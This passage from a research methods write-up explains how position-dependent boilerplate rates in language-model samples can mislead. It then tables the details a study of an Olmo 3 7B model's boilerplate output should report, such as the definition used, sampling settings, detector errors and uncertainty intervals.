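Boilerplate rates at different token positions can be misleading because short documents end before the later positions. If most templated shop pages end within 500 tokens, the samples still running at token 1,500 will mostly be articles and other long texts. The rate could then fall because the mix of documents has changed rather than because the model writes differently. Comparing positions only among documents of similar length would help. Footers are easier to study by counting backwards from the end-of-text marker.

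### What to report

On a web page about their study of memorised books, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?*, note that their claims depend entirely on how they measured memorisation. The same is true of boilerplate. For others to compare a rate with their own, its report has to include:

| Item | Example from this design |
|---|---|
| Model version | Olmo 3 7B, base and chat, with the identifier of each downloaded file |
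| Definition | Text that a template, software or legal routine places on many pages; requested notices excluded |
| Rate | Document rate, token rate and pieces per 1,000 tokens, with the tokeniser named |
| Minimum length | 50 tokens for corpus matches, none for patterns |
| Corpus | The Common Crawl releases searched, and the number of sites required |
| Input | The exact openings, requests and chat template |
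| Sampling settings | Temperature 1, no top-k or top-p limit, at most 2,048 tokens |
| End-of-text tokens | Samples cut at the first marker; later documents analysed separately |
| Removed samples | None, including duplicates and loops |
| Detector errors | Sensitivity and specificity for each condition, with the number of samples read |
| Labeller agreement | Kappa, and the rate according to each labeller |
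| Uncertainty | 95% intervals from resampling whole samples |
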